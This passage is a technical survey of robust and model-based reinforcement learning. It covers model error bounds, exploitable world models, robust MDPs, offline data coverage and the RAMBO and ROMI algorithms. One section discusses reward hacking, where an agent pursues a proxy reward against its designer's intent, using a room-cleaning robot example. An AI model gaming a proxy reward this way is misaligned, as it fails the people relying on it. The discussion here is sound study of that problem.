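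The condition "under every disturbance" is hard to meet. Suppose that 99% of a drone's recorded steps come from calm flights, where the model's δ is 0.0001, and 1% from windy ones, where it is 0.01. The average error over the recordings is about 0.0002. Putting this average into the formula gives a gap of about 2 at a horizon of 100, but the bound on the robust value is nearly 50 because the adversary can choose wind every time.

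*Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2024) has a lemma for adversaries that may alter the dynamics by a fixed amount in both the model and the true environment. A policy's robust values in the two then differ by at most the distance between the distributions over whole trajectories that the policy produces in each without the adversary. The model therefore has to be accurate only without the adversary, but it has to be accurate over whole trajectories, along which its errors can accumulate.

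### Average error and visited states

Engineers usually train a model to assign high probability to the recorded transitions, which keeps its average error on the data low. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that an agent's performance depends instead on the worst error it can exploit. A model may be right about 99% of transitions but wrong about one that the agent learns to visit repeatedly.

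*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the difference between a policy's true and predicted value exactly equals a sum of the model's errors in the states and actions that the policy visits in the true environment. Each error is weighted by how much it changes the reward or the predicted value of what follows. The model's accuracy should therefore be averaged over the policy's visits rather than over the recordings it was trained on. If the policy visits some states up to C times as often as the recordings do, the average error over its visits can be up to C times the average over the recordings. If it visits a state that the recordings never reached, no finite C exists, and low training error does not guarantee low error over the policy's visits.

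Planning in a learned model shifts an agent towards states whose value the model overestimates. An adversary also changes which states the agent visits. For example, a gust that tips a drone to 60 degrees takes it to states that are rare in ordinary flight data, where the model's predictions may be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Robust training therefore relies on the model most in the states where there is the least data.

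Data requirements grow accordingly. A single agent can learn a good policy from a fixed data set that covers only the states and actions of the best policy, provided that it treats everything else pessimistically. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, prove that this isn't enough against an opponent. Translated to the drone, their example has two routes and two kinds of wind:

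| | Wind 1 | Wind 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Route 2 | no data | 0.75 |

If the missing score is 0, route 1 is the robust choice, with a worst case of 0.25; if it is 1, route 2 is, with a worst case of 0.75. In both cases the data include the pair that the two sides end up playing (route 1 in wind 1, or route 2 in wind 2), but more flights of the three recorded kinds wouldn't show which route to choose. Cui and Du show that the data must cover the agent's best strategy against everything the opponent might do, and the opponent's best strategy against everything the agent might do, and that no weaker condition is sufficient.

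*Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies how to prepare an agent for altered dynamics using a fixed data set. It assumes that the data cover what the best robust policy would visit under every transition function in the uncertainty set. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) considers agents that collect their own data, and constructs problems in which efficient learning is still impossible unless the training environment itself is exploratory enough.

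In practice too, a model with low prediction error can plan badly. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three trained versions of LeWM on TwoRoom. The version with the lowest one-step prediction error was the worst at planning for distant goals. The versions also differed in how many past frames they used, so accuracy may not explain the difference in planning.

A model can also be inaccurate without doing harm. Dann and colleagues give the example of a room with a television showing static. A model that leaves out the static predicts the images badly, but it gives every policy its correct value.

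### Any two models disagree about some policies

A planner only compares policies, so it might not need accurate values as long as the model ranks policies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that correct ranking is itself too strict a requirement. Its central theorem is that any two models are exploitable, meaning they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

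The theorem holds for problems with finitely many states and actions, and for any policy set that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. Examples include the set of all policies, the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best one, and the set of policies that choose one action in each state with a probability of at least 0.99. The theorem therefore still applies when the agent is restricted to good or nearly deterministic policies.

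The proof compares the gradients of a policy's value under the two models. In a finite problem, this value is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, so it changes smoothly, and its gradient at each policy is the direction in which it rises fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises its value under one model and lowers it under the other. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.14) are only 8 degrees apart, but a small step of size t along (0.1, −1) raises the first value by about 0.1t and lowers the second by about 0.04t. A policy slightly ahead of the starting point in this direction and one slightly behind it therefore form a reversed pair.

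The remaining possibility is that the gradients point the same way wherever both are nonzero in the open set. The behaviour of a ratio of polynomials on a small region determines its behaviour everywhere, so the gradients must then agree in direction over the whole policy space. The two models would therefore rank all policies identically, which the theorem excludes.

The theorem concerns average values. A robust value is a minimum over disturbances and can have kinks where the worst disturbance changes, so the second half of the proof doesn't directly apply to it. The theorem also guarantees only that some pair of policies is ranked in opposite orders under the two models. A planner may never compare those two policies, and the best policy may be the same under both models.

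### Wrong models and wrong rewards

The definition of exploitable models copies an earlier one for reward hacking, in which an agent pursues a proxy for what its designer wants and does badly by the designer's standard. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and cleaning each room is worth 1 to the owner. If the robot gets a reward only for the attic, it prefers cleaning the attic alone (worth 1) to cleaning the other two rooms (worth 2). If it gets a reward for both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, even though cleaning the kitchen earns nothing.

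Skalse and colleagues had already proved the corresponding theorem for rewards, but their proof relies on a policy's value being linear in the reward function. The value isn't linear in the transition probabilities, because changing one transition changes which states come later. The gradient proof doesn't rely on linearity, so it covers both cases.

The two problems are not equivalent, however. For any pair of policies whose ranking a wrong model reverses, one can construct a wrong reward that reverses the same ranking in the true environment, but the converse does not always hold. If one reward function rewards pressing button 1 in every state and another rewards pressing button 2, they rank the policies "always press 1" and "always press 2" in opposite orders. No error in the transition model could reverse this ranking, because what happens after a press doesn't affect the reward.

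Proxy rewards and transition models also differ when the agent has only finitely many policies to choose from, as a sampling planner does. Skalse and colleagues proved that there is always a proxy reward that creates or breaks ties between policies without reversing the order of any pair. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a minor condition that their proof needs.) No such general result holds for transition models, and the same paper gives a counterexample with two states and three policies. One policy earns 1 at every step, another earns 0, and the third's return falls between theirs, whatever the transitions are. Every model therefore ranks the three in the same order, so no unexploitable model ranks them differently from the true environment.

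This is less alarming than the paper's abstract suggests, because no model in the counterexample is exploitable. There is still no general test, since the paper leaves open whether there are necessary and sufficient conditions on a task and a finite policy set for a different but unexploitable model to exist. For a given set of candidate policies, the simulation lemma provides a cruder check. If the predicted values of two policies differ by more than twice the lemma's bound, their order in the true environment is the same. Zhu and colleagues use a similar comparison to decide whether an agent should act on its model's advice.

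### How large a reversal can be

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* acknowledges that a reversal by a thousandth of a point rarely matters. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) similarly calls the definition of unhackable rewards "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a definition of reward hacking should set a threshold for the true reward.

The exploitability paper therefore adds a tolerance ε. Two models are ε-exploitable if one of them prefers π to π′ by more than ε while the other prefers π′ to π by more than ε. Adding these two inequalities shows that the two models' values for π and π′ must differ by more than 2ε in total. By the simulation lemma, the total difference is at most twice the tight bound. So if the bound is no larger than ε, such a pair cannot exist. The paper sets the bound equal to ε and solves for the effective horizon. It calls the result the safe horizon, H:

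$$H \;=\; \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2} \;+\; \sqrt{\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\right)^{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}}$$

With a tolerance of ε = 1, which is one step's maximum reward, and a model error of δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing δ to 0.0001 extends it to 101, so a model has to be a hundred times as accurate for the agent to plan about ten times as far ahead. The paper also gives a rule of thumb, √(ε/δ), which yields 10 and 100 here and never overestimates the safe horizon.

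The safe horizon is the longest that holds for every pair of models with error δ. To show this, the paper uses two actions, one that keeps the agent in a rewarding state and one that drops it out with probability δ. The actions' roles are swapped between the two models. With δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 100, the better action in each model scores 100 and the other scores 50.3, so an error of one percentage point reverses the ranking of the actions, with a gap of about half the possible score.

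Most errors fall in less harmful places. The paper also compares models of a small three-state problem at a horizon of 10, for policies that choose one action with the same probability in every state. A model with δ = 0.64 had a largest reversal of 4.35, against a bound of 8.52. Another, with δ = 0.81 and a higher bound of 8.79, had a largest reversal of only 0.66. A third mixed the true probabilities with random noise, giving δ = 0.14, and reversed no pair. δ alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular model will mislead a planner.

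A pair of policies counts as ε-exploitable only if one is better by more than ε in the model and the other is better by more than ε in the true environment. A planner might therefore choose π′ over π for a predicted advantage of less than ε when π is truly better by much more than ε, and the pair wouldn't count. Within the safe horizon, the simulation lemma still limits the true loss to 2ε. Beyond it, ε-unexploitability alone does not rule out a large loss. This matters late in a search, when the remaining candidates have nearly equal predicted values.

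Two plans can also have nearly equal average values but very different worst cases, so a small model error can make a planner choose the much less robust one. In the earlier example, route A scores 10 in calm weather and 2 in wind, while route B scores 7 and 6. If wind blows 44% of the time, B has the better average, 6.56 against 6.48. Under a model that estimates 42%, A has the better average, 6.64 against 6.58. Both differences are under a tenth of a point, but switching from B to A lowers the drone's worst score from 6 to 2. If an agent has to be robust, the tolerance must therefore apply to robust values.

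### Planning less far ahead

If the model can't be made more accurate, the agent can plan over a shorter horizon. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied an agent whose owner judges it with a discount factor γ_eval, but which plans with a smaller one, γ. The planning loss is the value that the agent gives up, in the worst starting state, compared with the truly best policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 and n samples of every state and action, they show that with probability at least 1 − p,

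$$\text{planning loss} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)} \;+\; \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{p}}$$

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that are optimal under at least one possible transition function when the agent plans with γ. The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second is the loss from the model's errors, and it grows with γ because errors compound and more policies become candidates. At γ = 0, the agent looks only at the immediate reward, so only one policy can be optimal if there are no ties. As γ approaches 1, nearly every policy is optimal under some transition function, and the agent can pick one that only fits noise in its data. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting.

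The bound is weak as a numerical guarantee. With γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the first term alone is 90 out of a possible 100. But experiments did show the pattern it predicts. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, fitted models to between 5 and 50 short recordings, and planned with different values of γ. As γ increased, the chosen policy's value in the model kept rising, while its value in the true environment rose and then fell. The best γ increased with the amount of data but stayed below 0.65 on average, an effective horizon of less than 3, even though the evaluation used γ_eval = 0.99. These problems probably exaggerate the benefit of short horizons, because each action leads to one of five random states, which leaves little to gain from planning ahead.

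Tests on simulated control tasks gave similar results. *HaM-World* (2026) varied how many steps ahead a CEM planner looked on four tasks while keeping the trained models fixed. The best setting was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, the return on three of the four tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the planner's usual 6.

The best horizon depends on the task and the data, so it has to be chosen by testing. Jiang and colleagues split the recordings into three parts, planned in a model fitted to two of them, and scored the resulting policy in a model fitted to the third. The γ they selected this way did almost as well as the best fixed γ for each amount of data. However, the third part comes from the same recordings, so if none of them contain wind, the test can't show how the policy would perform in wind.

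A shorter horizon also makes a robust agent give less weight to distant dangers. A crash 50 steps ahead has 61% of the weight of an immediate one when γ = 0.99, but only 0.5% when γ = 0.9. With the lower γ, the agent may therefore fly towards a danger that its model predicts correctly.

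## When does a worst-case result in a model become a guarantee?

The simulation lemma compares the true environment with one model, so its guarantee weakens as that model's largest error grows. In robust planning, an engineer instead gathers every model that might be true into an uncertainty set and scores each policy by its worst value over the set. If the true dynamics are in the set, the policy's true value can't be lower than that score, even if the best-fitting model is quite wrong.

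### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust Markov decision process has a whole set 𝒫 of transition functions where an ordinary one has a single P. The agent solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P' \in \mathcal{P}}\ J(\pi; P')$$

Grand-Clément's lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) trace the idea to a 1973 paper. Much of the current theory goes back to two later works. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, attached a set of possible next-state distributions to each state-action pair. He proved that the main results of ordinary dynamic programming carry over if the sets have a property called rectangularity. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices*, showed that the value of the game between the agent and the adversary doesn't depend on who commits first, and derived a similar algorithm from this.

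*Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) sorts uncertainty sets into parametric, moment-based and discrepancy-based ones. For a drone, a parametric set might contain one model for each possible payload mass, and a moment-based set might limit the mean and variance of the drone's drift. The usual set is discrepancy-based. It contains every model within some distance of the estimate, and that distance can be smaller where there are more data. If a drone crashed on 10 of 1,000 recorded flights along a ridge, a 95% confidence interval for the crash probability runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and the set could allow any value in that range.

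### The containment argument

Suppose that the true dynamics P are in 𝒫. Then for every policy π,

$$\min_{P' \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi; P') \;\le\; J(\pi; P)$$

because the minimum over a set can't exceed the value at any one member. So if the robust policy has a worst-case value of z, its true value is at least z.

With real data, engineers can't be certain that P is in the set, but they can control the probability that it is. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, build a confidence region that contains the unknown parameters with probability 1 − β, then find the policy with the best worst case over it. That policy achieves at least its worst-case value with confidence 1 − β or more.

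The region has to contain the true values for every state and action at once. With 100 independent intervals at 95% confidence each, the chance that all contain the truth is 0.6%. Raising each to 99.95% brings the overall confidence to at least 95%, but it widens the intervals and lowers the worst case.

The inequality holds for any policy, however the engineer found it, so one could plan on the best-fitting model alone and compute the resulting policy's worst case afterwards. But the inequality concerns an average, so a single flight can do worse than the guarantee. Rigter (2022) points out in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that the usual robust objective is the expected value in the worst model, which doesn't account for how much the score varies from run to run.

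### Letting the adversary choose separately at each state

The containment argument gives no method for computing the minimum. For a general set, even deciding whether a fixed policy's worst-case value is below a given number can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size. In the proof that Grand-Clément presents, an agent moves through a network of towns and earns 1 whenever it is in its home town. An adversary chooses the probabilities of travelling along each road, but the probabilities of arriving in any town must add up to 1. The adversary minimizes the agent's earnings by sending the agent on a tour of all the other towns before it returns home. Computing the worst case would therefore reveal whether such a tour exists, which is a well-known hard problem.

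The difficulty comes from the condition on arrivals, which links the adversary's choices in different towns. A set is rectangular if there are no such links, so that the adversary can choose the transition probabilities at each state without regard to the others. In the simplest version, it also chooses separately for each action. The best worst-case value V(s) from each state then satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\bigl[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s') \,\bigr]$$

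where 𝒫ₛ,ₐ is the set of allowed next-state distributions for state s and action a. An algorithm can start from any guess for V, apply the right-hand side at every state, and repeat. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ.

If the adversary chooses separately for each state but not for each action, a similar equation holds for convex sets, though the agent may have to randomise its actions. Grand-Clément proves that, among closed convex sets, only rectangular ones have an equation of this kind that gives the right answer for all rewards, starting states and discount factors.

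Rectangularity can make an agent too cautious. Suppose a drone has to fly out and back. On an exposed route, it scores 5 for a leg with a tailwind and 2 for a leg with a headwind. On a sheltered route, it scores 3 for each leg. The wind blows steadily from the east or from the west, so a headwind on the way out is a tailwind on the way home. The exposed route therefore scores 7 in either wind, and the sheltered one scores 6. If the set is rectangular, however, the adversary can choose a headwind for both legs. This lowers the worst case on the exposed route to 4, so the agent takes the sheltered route. Its guarantee of 6 is valid, but it scores one point less than it could have because the set includes a wind pattern that can't occur.

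Enlarging a set until it is rectangular can only lower the minimum, so the guarantee remains valid. It is also appropriate if the wind can change direction during the flight. Grand-Clément considers an adversary that may choose new transition probabilities at every step, after seeing the current state. Against a policy that depends only on the current state, the worst case under this adversary equals the worst case over the smallest rectangular set containing 𝒫. A rectangular set therefore suits disturbances that change from step to step, but it is often too pessimistic when the dynamics are unknown and fixed.

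When the dynamics are fixed, the agent can also learn about them as it acts. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent chooses between two actions at every other step. One action always leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with no reward, but the agent doesn't know which is which. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the best policy without memory picks at random each time and has a worst-case value of 2.37. A policy that picks at random once, then repeats the action if it was rewarded and switches if it wasn't, has a worst-case value of 4.29. If the adversary can swap the two actions at every visit, memory doesn't help, and the best worst-case value is again 2.37.

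### Does the set contain the truth?

With finitely many states, engineers can build a confidence region from transition counts. For larger problems, they usually have to assume that the true dynamics belong to some class of models ℳ, such as all the functions that a particular neural network can represent. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) makes this assumption in its main theorems. The assumption can fail in ways that more data won't fix. If a drone's thrust depends on its battery charge and the network receives only position and speed as inputs, no setting of the network's weights gives the true dynamics.

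If the true environment is slightly outside the set, the guarantee weakens gradually. If some model in the set misplaces at most a share δ of the probability at every state and action, then by the simulation lemma, the policy's true value can fall below the worst case over the set by no more than the lemma's bound.

Containment also depends on which conditions the true environment includes. A confidence region fitted to calm flights is designed to contain the dynamics of calm flight. The windy dynamics may be outside it, and more calm data make this more likely, because the region shrinks around the calm dynamics. A policy that happened to withstand some wind because the region was wide may lose that protection when the engineer refits the model with more calm flights.

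The worst-case score is guaranteed in wind only if the uncertainty set contains every windy version of the environment. If the calm model is within δ of the true calm dynamics, and wind moves at most a share η of the probability at any state and action, every windy version is within δ + η of the model. A rectangular set with that radius also covers wind that changes from step to step. More data from calm flights can reduce δ, but choosing η requires data from windy flights or a physical argument.

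### A weak adversary gives a false guarantee

Suppose a drone's route scores 10 in calm weather, 8 in a light breeze and 2 in strong wind, and the set contains all three versions. If the adversary's search stops at the breeze, the reported worst case is 8, but the drone will score 2 if the true environment has strong wind. An incomplete search can miss the set's minimum, so its result is not a guaranteed lower bound on the true value, even when the set contains the true environment.

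Some approximations are safe because they underestimate the worst-case value, as enlarging the uncertainty set does. Stopping the iterative algorithm early is also safe if it starts low enough. With a fixed policy and rewards that are never negative, an engineer can start from V = 0, and each round then raises the estimate towards the policy's worst-case value without exceeding it. Starting from the highest possible value gives estimates that are too high until the algorithm converges. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, they could still be up to 37 too high after 100 rounds.

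Neither precaution helps much when the model is a large neural network. The adversary is then usually another learning algorithm that follows gradients, and it may stop at a model that is bad but not the worst. Keeping the guarantee would require a proof that no model in the set is worse, which is much harder than finding a bad model.

### What a fixed data set can guarantee

Uehara and Sun study an agent that has n recorded transitions and cannot collect more. They fit the model P̂ that makes the recordings most likely and define the uncertainty set as

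$$\mathcal{P}_D = \left\{ P' \in \mathcal{M} \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\left[ \mathrm{TV}\bigl(\widehat{P}(\cdot|s,a),\, P'(\cdot|s,a)\bigr)^2 \right] \le \xi \right\}$$

Here TV is total variation distance, and the average is over the recorded states and actions, D. The tolerance ξ shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If ξ is chosen correctly and the true dynamics are in ℳ, they are in this set with high probability, so the worst case over the set is a lower bound on the true value of every policy. Rigter and colleagues use this result as the theoretical basis for *RAMBO-RL*, which trains the model as the adversary.

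The guarantee also limits how much the robust policy π̂ can lose by being cautious. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a finite class ℳ, with probability at least 1 − β, every comparison policy π* satisfies

$$J(\pi^*; P) - J(\hat\pi; P) \;\le\; \frac{c_1}{(1-\gamma)^2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi^*} \ln\left(c_2 |\mathcal{M}| / \beta\right)}{n}}$$

where c₁ and c₂ are constants and |ℳ| is the number of models in the class. Rigter and colleagues restate a version for more general classes.

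The proof starts from the containment argument, which shows that the true value of π̂ is at least its worst-case value. That worst-case value is at least the worst-case value of π*, because π̂ has the highest worst-case value of any policy. The loss therefore can't exceed the gap between the true value of π* and its own worst-case value. This gap depends only on how well the data describe the places that π* visits.

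The coverage coefficient C measures how well they do so:

$$C_{\pi^*} = \max_{P' \in \mathcal{M}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \pi^*}\left[\mathrm{TV}(P'(\cdot|s,a), P(\cdot|s,a))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \rho}\left[\mathrm{TV}(P'(\cdot|s,a), P(\cdot|s,a))^2\right]}$$

The numerator is a model's average squared error over the states and actions that π* visits, and the denominator is the average over ρ, the distribution of the recordings. C is large if some model in the class is accurate on the recordings but wrong where π* goes. C is at most the largest ratio of how often π* visits a state and action to how often they occur in the data. If a policy spends 20% of its time in a canyon that accounts for 1% of the recordings, and no other place is more underrepresented, C is at most 20. The bound may then require 20 times as many recordings as it would for a policy that flies where the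 data were collected. If there are no recordings from the canyon, C can be infinite, and the theorem then gives no guarantee relative to that policy.

The bound is a weak numerical guarantee. For finitely many states, Uehara and Sun replace log |ℳ| with the product of the number of states squared, the number of actions and a logarithmic factor. With 100 states, 4 actions, an effective horizon of 10 and C = 1, reducing the bound to 1 takes about 400 million recordings, even ignoring constants and logarithms. The lower bound on the policy's value may be more useful in practice, if somebody can compute it.

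The constraint that defines the set of models is an average over the data, so where there are no data, a model only has to belong to ℳ. The formula in *RAMBO-RL* omits that requirement, so the adversary can make every unrecorded action lead to a crash, whether or not such a crash is possible. It also means that, where there are no data, the set is certain to include the true environment's behavior.

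Even where there are data, the adversary can concentrate its changes. With ξ = 0.0001, it can misplace 1% of the probability at every recorded step, or all of it at one step in ten thousand. Larger changes in one state leave less room for changes in others, so the set isn't rectangular. By Grand-Clément's result, no equation of the kind above can solve the problem for every choice of rewards. Rigter and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the worst model in the set, and their algorithm searches for it approximately with gradients. The theorem applies to the exact solution, so it motivates the algorithm but doesn't guarantee the performance of the policy the algorithm returns.

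### Linear control and the price of caution

In linear control, engineers can carry out each of these steps with known error bounds. The state at the next step is

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t$$

where u is the control, w is random noise, and A and B are matrices. The cost is the long-run average of a quadratic function of x and u, so the controller has to weigh deviations against effort. If A and B are known, there is an exact formula for the best controller. Because the agent now minimises a cost, the worst case is a maximum, and the guarantee is an upper limit on the true cost.

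Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, estimated the system matrices A and B from a few experiments, bounded the error in the estimates, and designed a single controller to work for every system within that bound. Their method minimises an upper bound on the worst-case cost, so it can overstate that cost but not understate it. They proved that the extra cost, compared with the best controller for the true system, grows at most in proportion to the estimation error ε. In simulations with little data, their controllers could stabilise systems that controllers ignoring the model's uncertainty failed to stabilise.

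Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) analysed the simpler approach of treating the estimates as correct in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*. If ε is small enough, its extra cost grows only with ε². With 100 times as much data, ε falls by a factor of about 10, so the bound falls by a factor of about 10 for the robust method and about 100 for the simple one.

A one-dimensional example shows where each approach is better. Let x be a drone's deviation from its planned height. At each step, x becomes ax + u plus random noise with variance 1, where a is an unknown number and u is the control. The engineer wants to minimize the average of x² + u², estimates that a = 1, and considers rules of the form u = −kx. Planning on the estimate gives k = 0.62. If a could be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, the rule with the best worst case has k = 0.70. For a range of 0.3 to 1.7, that rule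 has k = 1.

| Possible range of a | True a | Lowest possible cost | Cost when planning on the estimate | Cost when planning for the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.48 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.64 |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.77 | 1.80 | 1.77 |
| 0.3 to 1.7 | 0.3 | 1.05 | 1.54 | 3.92 |
| 0.3 to 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| 0.3 to 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.20 | grows without limit | 3.92 |

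With the narrow range, caution makes little difference. It raises the cost by about 1% if the estimate is right and lowers it by about 1.5% if a is at the top of the range. With the wide range, caution raises the cost by 24% if the estimate is right, but it keeps the drone stable if a is 1.7.

The cost is nearly flat around the best k, so planning on the estimate works well when the error is small. The same is true of the robust rule. Halving the narrow range cuts the rule's extra cost when the estimate is right from 0.021 to 0.005, about a quarter of its earlier value. The linear bound of Dean and colleagues therefore doesn't mean that a robust controller's extra cost must grow in proportion to ε.

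An engineer can also have a guarantee without planning for the worst case, because the containment argument applies to any policy. Over the narrow range, the cost of the controller planned on the estimate never exceeds 1.80, close to the robust controller's limit of 1.77. Over the wide range, the same check shows that this controller can become unstable, so the engineer knows a more cautious design is necessary.

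Two features of this example limit how far it generalises. The cost changes smoothly with k as long as the system is stable, but for a drone choosing between two routes or flying close to a wall, a small error can raise the cost sharply. The narrow range also depends on a being uncertain only because data is limited. If a changes with the payload, more measurements won't narrow its range, and a drone that carries both light and heavy loads may always need the cautious controller.

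## What is gained by training the model itself as the adversary?

*RAMBO-RL*, by Rigter and colleagues, proposes an algorithm called RAMBO that searches for the worst plausible model. It trains the network that predicts the environment to fit the recordings and to lower the agent's score at the same time.

### How RAMBO works

1. The algorithm fits seven neural networks to the recordings and keeps the five that best predict transitions held back for testing. Each network outputs a normal distribution over the next state and reward.
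2. Starting from recorded states, it runs the current policy for two or five steps in one of the five networks, picked at random, and stores the results.
3. It updates the policy to raise its value, using equal parts recorded and simulated steps. It also trains a critic, a network that estimates future reward.
4. It updates the five networks to lower the policy's value while they still fit the recordings.

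Steps 2 to 4 repeat 2,000 times. In step 4, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights φ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \lambda\, V^{\pi}_{\phi} \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim D}\left[\log \widehat{P}_\phi(s', r \mid s, a)\right]$$

The likelihood term on the right is large when the model gives a low probability to what actually happened in the recordings D. The value term on the left is the policy's value in the model, and λ sets its weight. To lower that value, the algorithm needs its gradient:

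$$\nabla_\phi V^{\pi}_{\phi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\bigl(r + \gamma V^{\pi}_{\phi}(s') - Q^{\pi}_{\phi}(s,a)\bigr)\, \nabla_\phi \log \widehat{P}_\phi(s', r \mid s, a)\right]$$

The average is over the steps the policy takes inside the model, with earlier steps counting for more. Q is the critic's estimate of the value of action a, and r + γV(s′) is the value of one outcome, so the bracket measures how much better than expected that outcome is. The factor after the bracket is the change in the model's weights that would make the outcome more likely. Since the algorithm moves against the gradient, better-than-expected outcomes become less likely in the model and worse-than-expected ones more likely.

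Suppose a manoeuvre leads to an outcome worth 8 half the time and one worth 4 otherwise, both in the recordings and in the fitted model. If the policy performs it as often as it appears in the recordings, then with the usual λ of 0.0003 the adversarial and likelihood terms balance when the model gives the good outcome a probability of 49.97%. (This calculation leaves out RAMBO's rescaling of the bracket.) If the recordings don't contain the manoeuvre, the likelihood term doesn't counteract the adversarial term, and the probability of the good outcome can keep falling towards zero.

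Rigter and colleagues demonstrate this on a toy problem where actions range from −1 to 1 but the recordings cover only −0.3 to 0.3. An agent trained in the ordinary fitted model chose an action near 1, where the model wrongly predicted a high reward. With RAMBO, the agent settled on about 0.3, the best action in the recordings. They set λ to 0.03 for this problem, a hundred times the usual value.

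In the theory behind RAMBO, λ should adjust until the model stays within a fixed distance of the best fit. The algorithm instead keeps λ constant, so the size of its uncertainty set depends on how training goes.

### Scores on recorded data

Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on D4RL, a benchmark of recordings from simulated robots, on which random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores about 100. The main comparison has twelve datasets, with four levels of data quality for each of three robots: the HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2D. RAMBO scored 826 in total, and MOReL, the best earlier method in the comparison, scored 773. On six maze datasets, RAMBO scored only 67 in total, while IQL, which learns without a model, scored 378.

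Without the adversarial updates, the main total fell from 826 to 694. This drop overstates what the adversary contributes. For each dataset, Rigter and colleagues tried three settings, including one with no adversary (λ = 0), and reported the best. The setting with no adversary was best on four of the twelve datasets. They also chose the best setting by running the policies in the simulator, which a team with only recorded data cannot do. When they chose using only training statistics, the total was 785.

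The results for individual settings allow a cleaner comparison. With five-step rollouts on every dataset, switching the adversary on raised the total score from 684 to 740. Almost all of the benefit came from Hopper, whose four scores rose by 114 points altogether. The HalfCheetah scores rose by 5 and the Walker2D scores fell by 63, though some of that fall may be chance because Walker2D scores varied a lot between training runs.

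Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, reran RAMBO alongside newer methods. The table gives totals over the same twelve datasets.

| Method | Protection against model errors | Total reported in 2022 | Total reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMBO | adversarial model | 826 | 804 |
| RAMBO, no adversary | short rollouts only | 694 | – |
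| CQL | learns without a model | 767 | 709 |
| MOPO | penalty for uncertain predictions | 413 | 770 |
| MOBILE | penalty for uncertain predictions | – | 858 |
| Count-MORL | penalty for rarely recorded situations | – | 928 |
| ROMI | adversarial target for the model | – | 954 |

MOPO's total differs by 356 points between the two comparisons, nearly three times the effect of removing RAMBO's adversary. In 2022 RAMBO scored twice as high as MOPO, but in the rerun it led by 34 points. Software and tuning can evidently affect scores more than the differences between methods that these tables are supposed to measure.

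### Controlling how pessimistic the model becomes

Qiao and colleagues also tested whether RAMBO's adversary has any effect at its usual strength. On HalfCheetah recordings of mixed quality, values of λ from 0 to 0.005 gave about the same estimates of the policy's value. The estimates fell sharply at 0.05 and 0.1, and training collapsed at 0.1. So on that dataset there was hardly any usable range of λ between no visible effect and ruined training. This agrees with the small HalfCheetah gains above, though the weak adversary clearly mattered on Hopper.

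ROMI, proposed by Qiao and colleagues, gives the adversary a target value instead of a direction. For each recorded transition, it samples states within a distance ξ of the recorded next state and takes the lowest of their values as the target. The model should predict a next state with about that value. A state can have the right value and still be physically wrong, so ROMI fits the model to the recordings as usual and uses the target only to weight each transition. Training remained stable for every ξ tested, from 0.01 to 10, and a larger ξ reliably gave lower value estimates.

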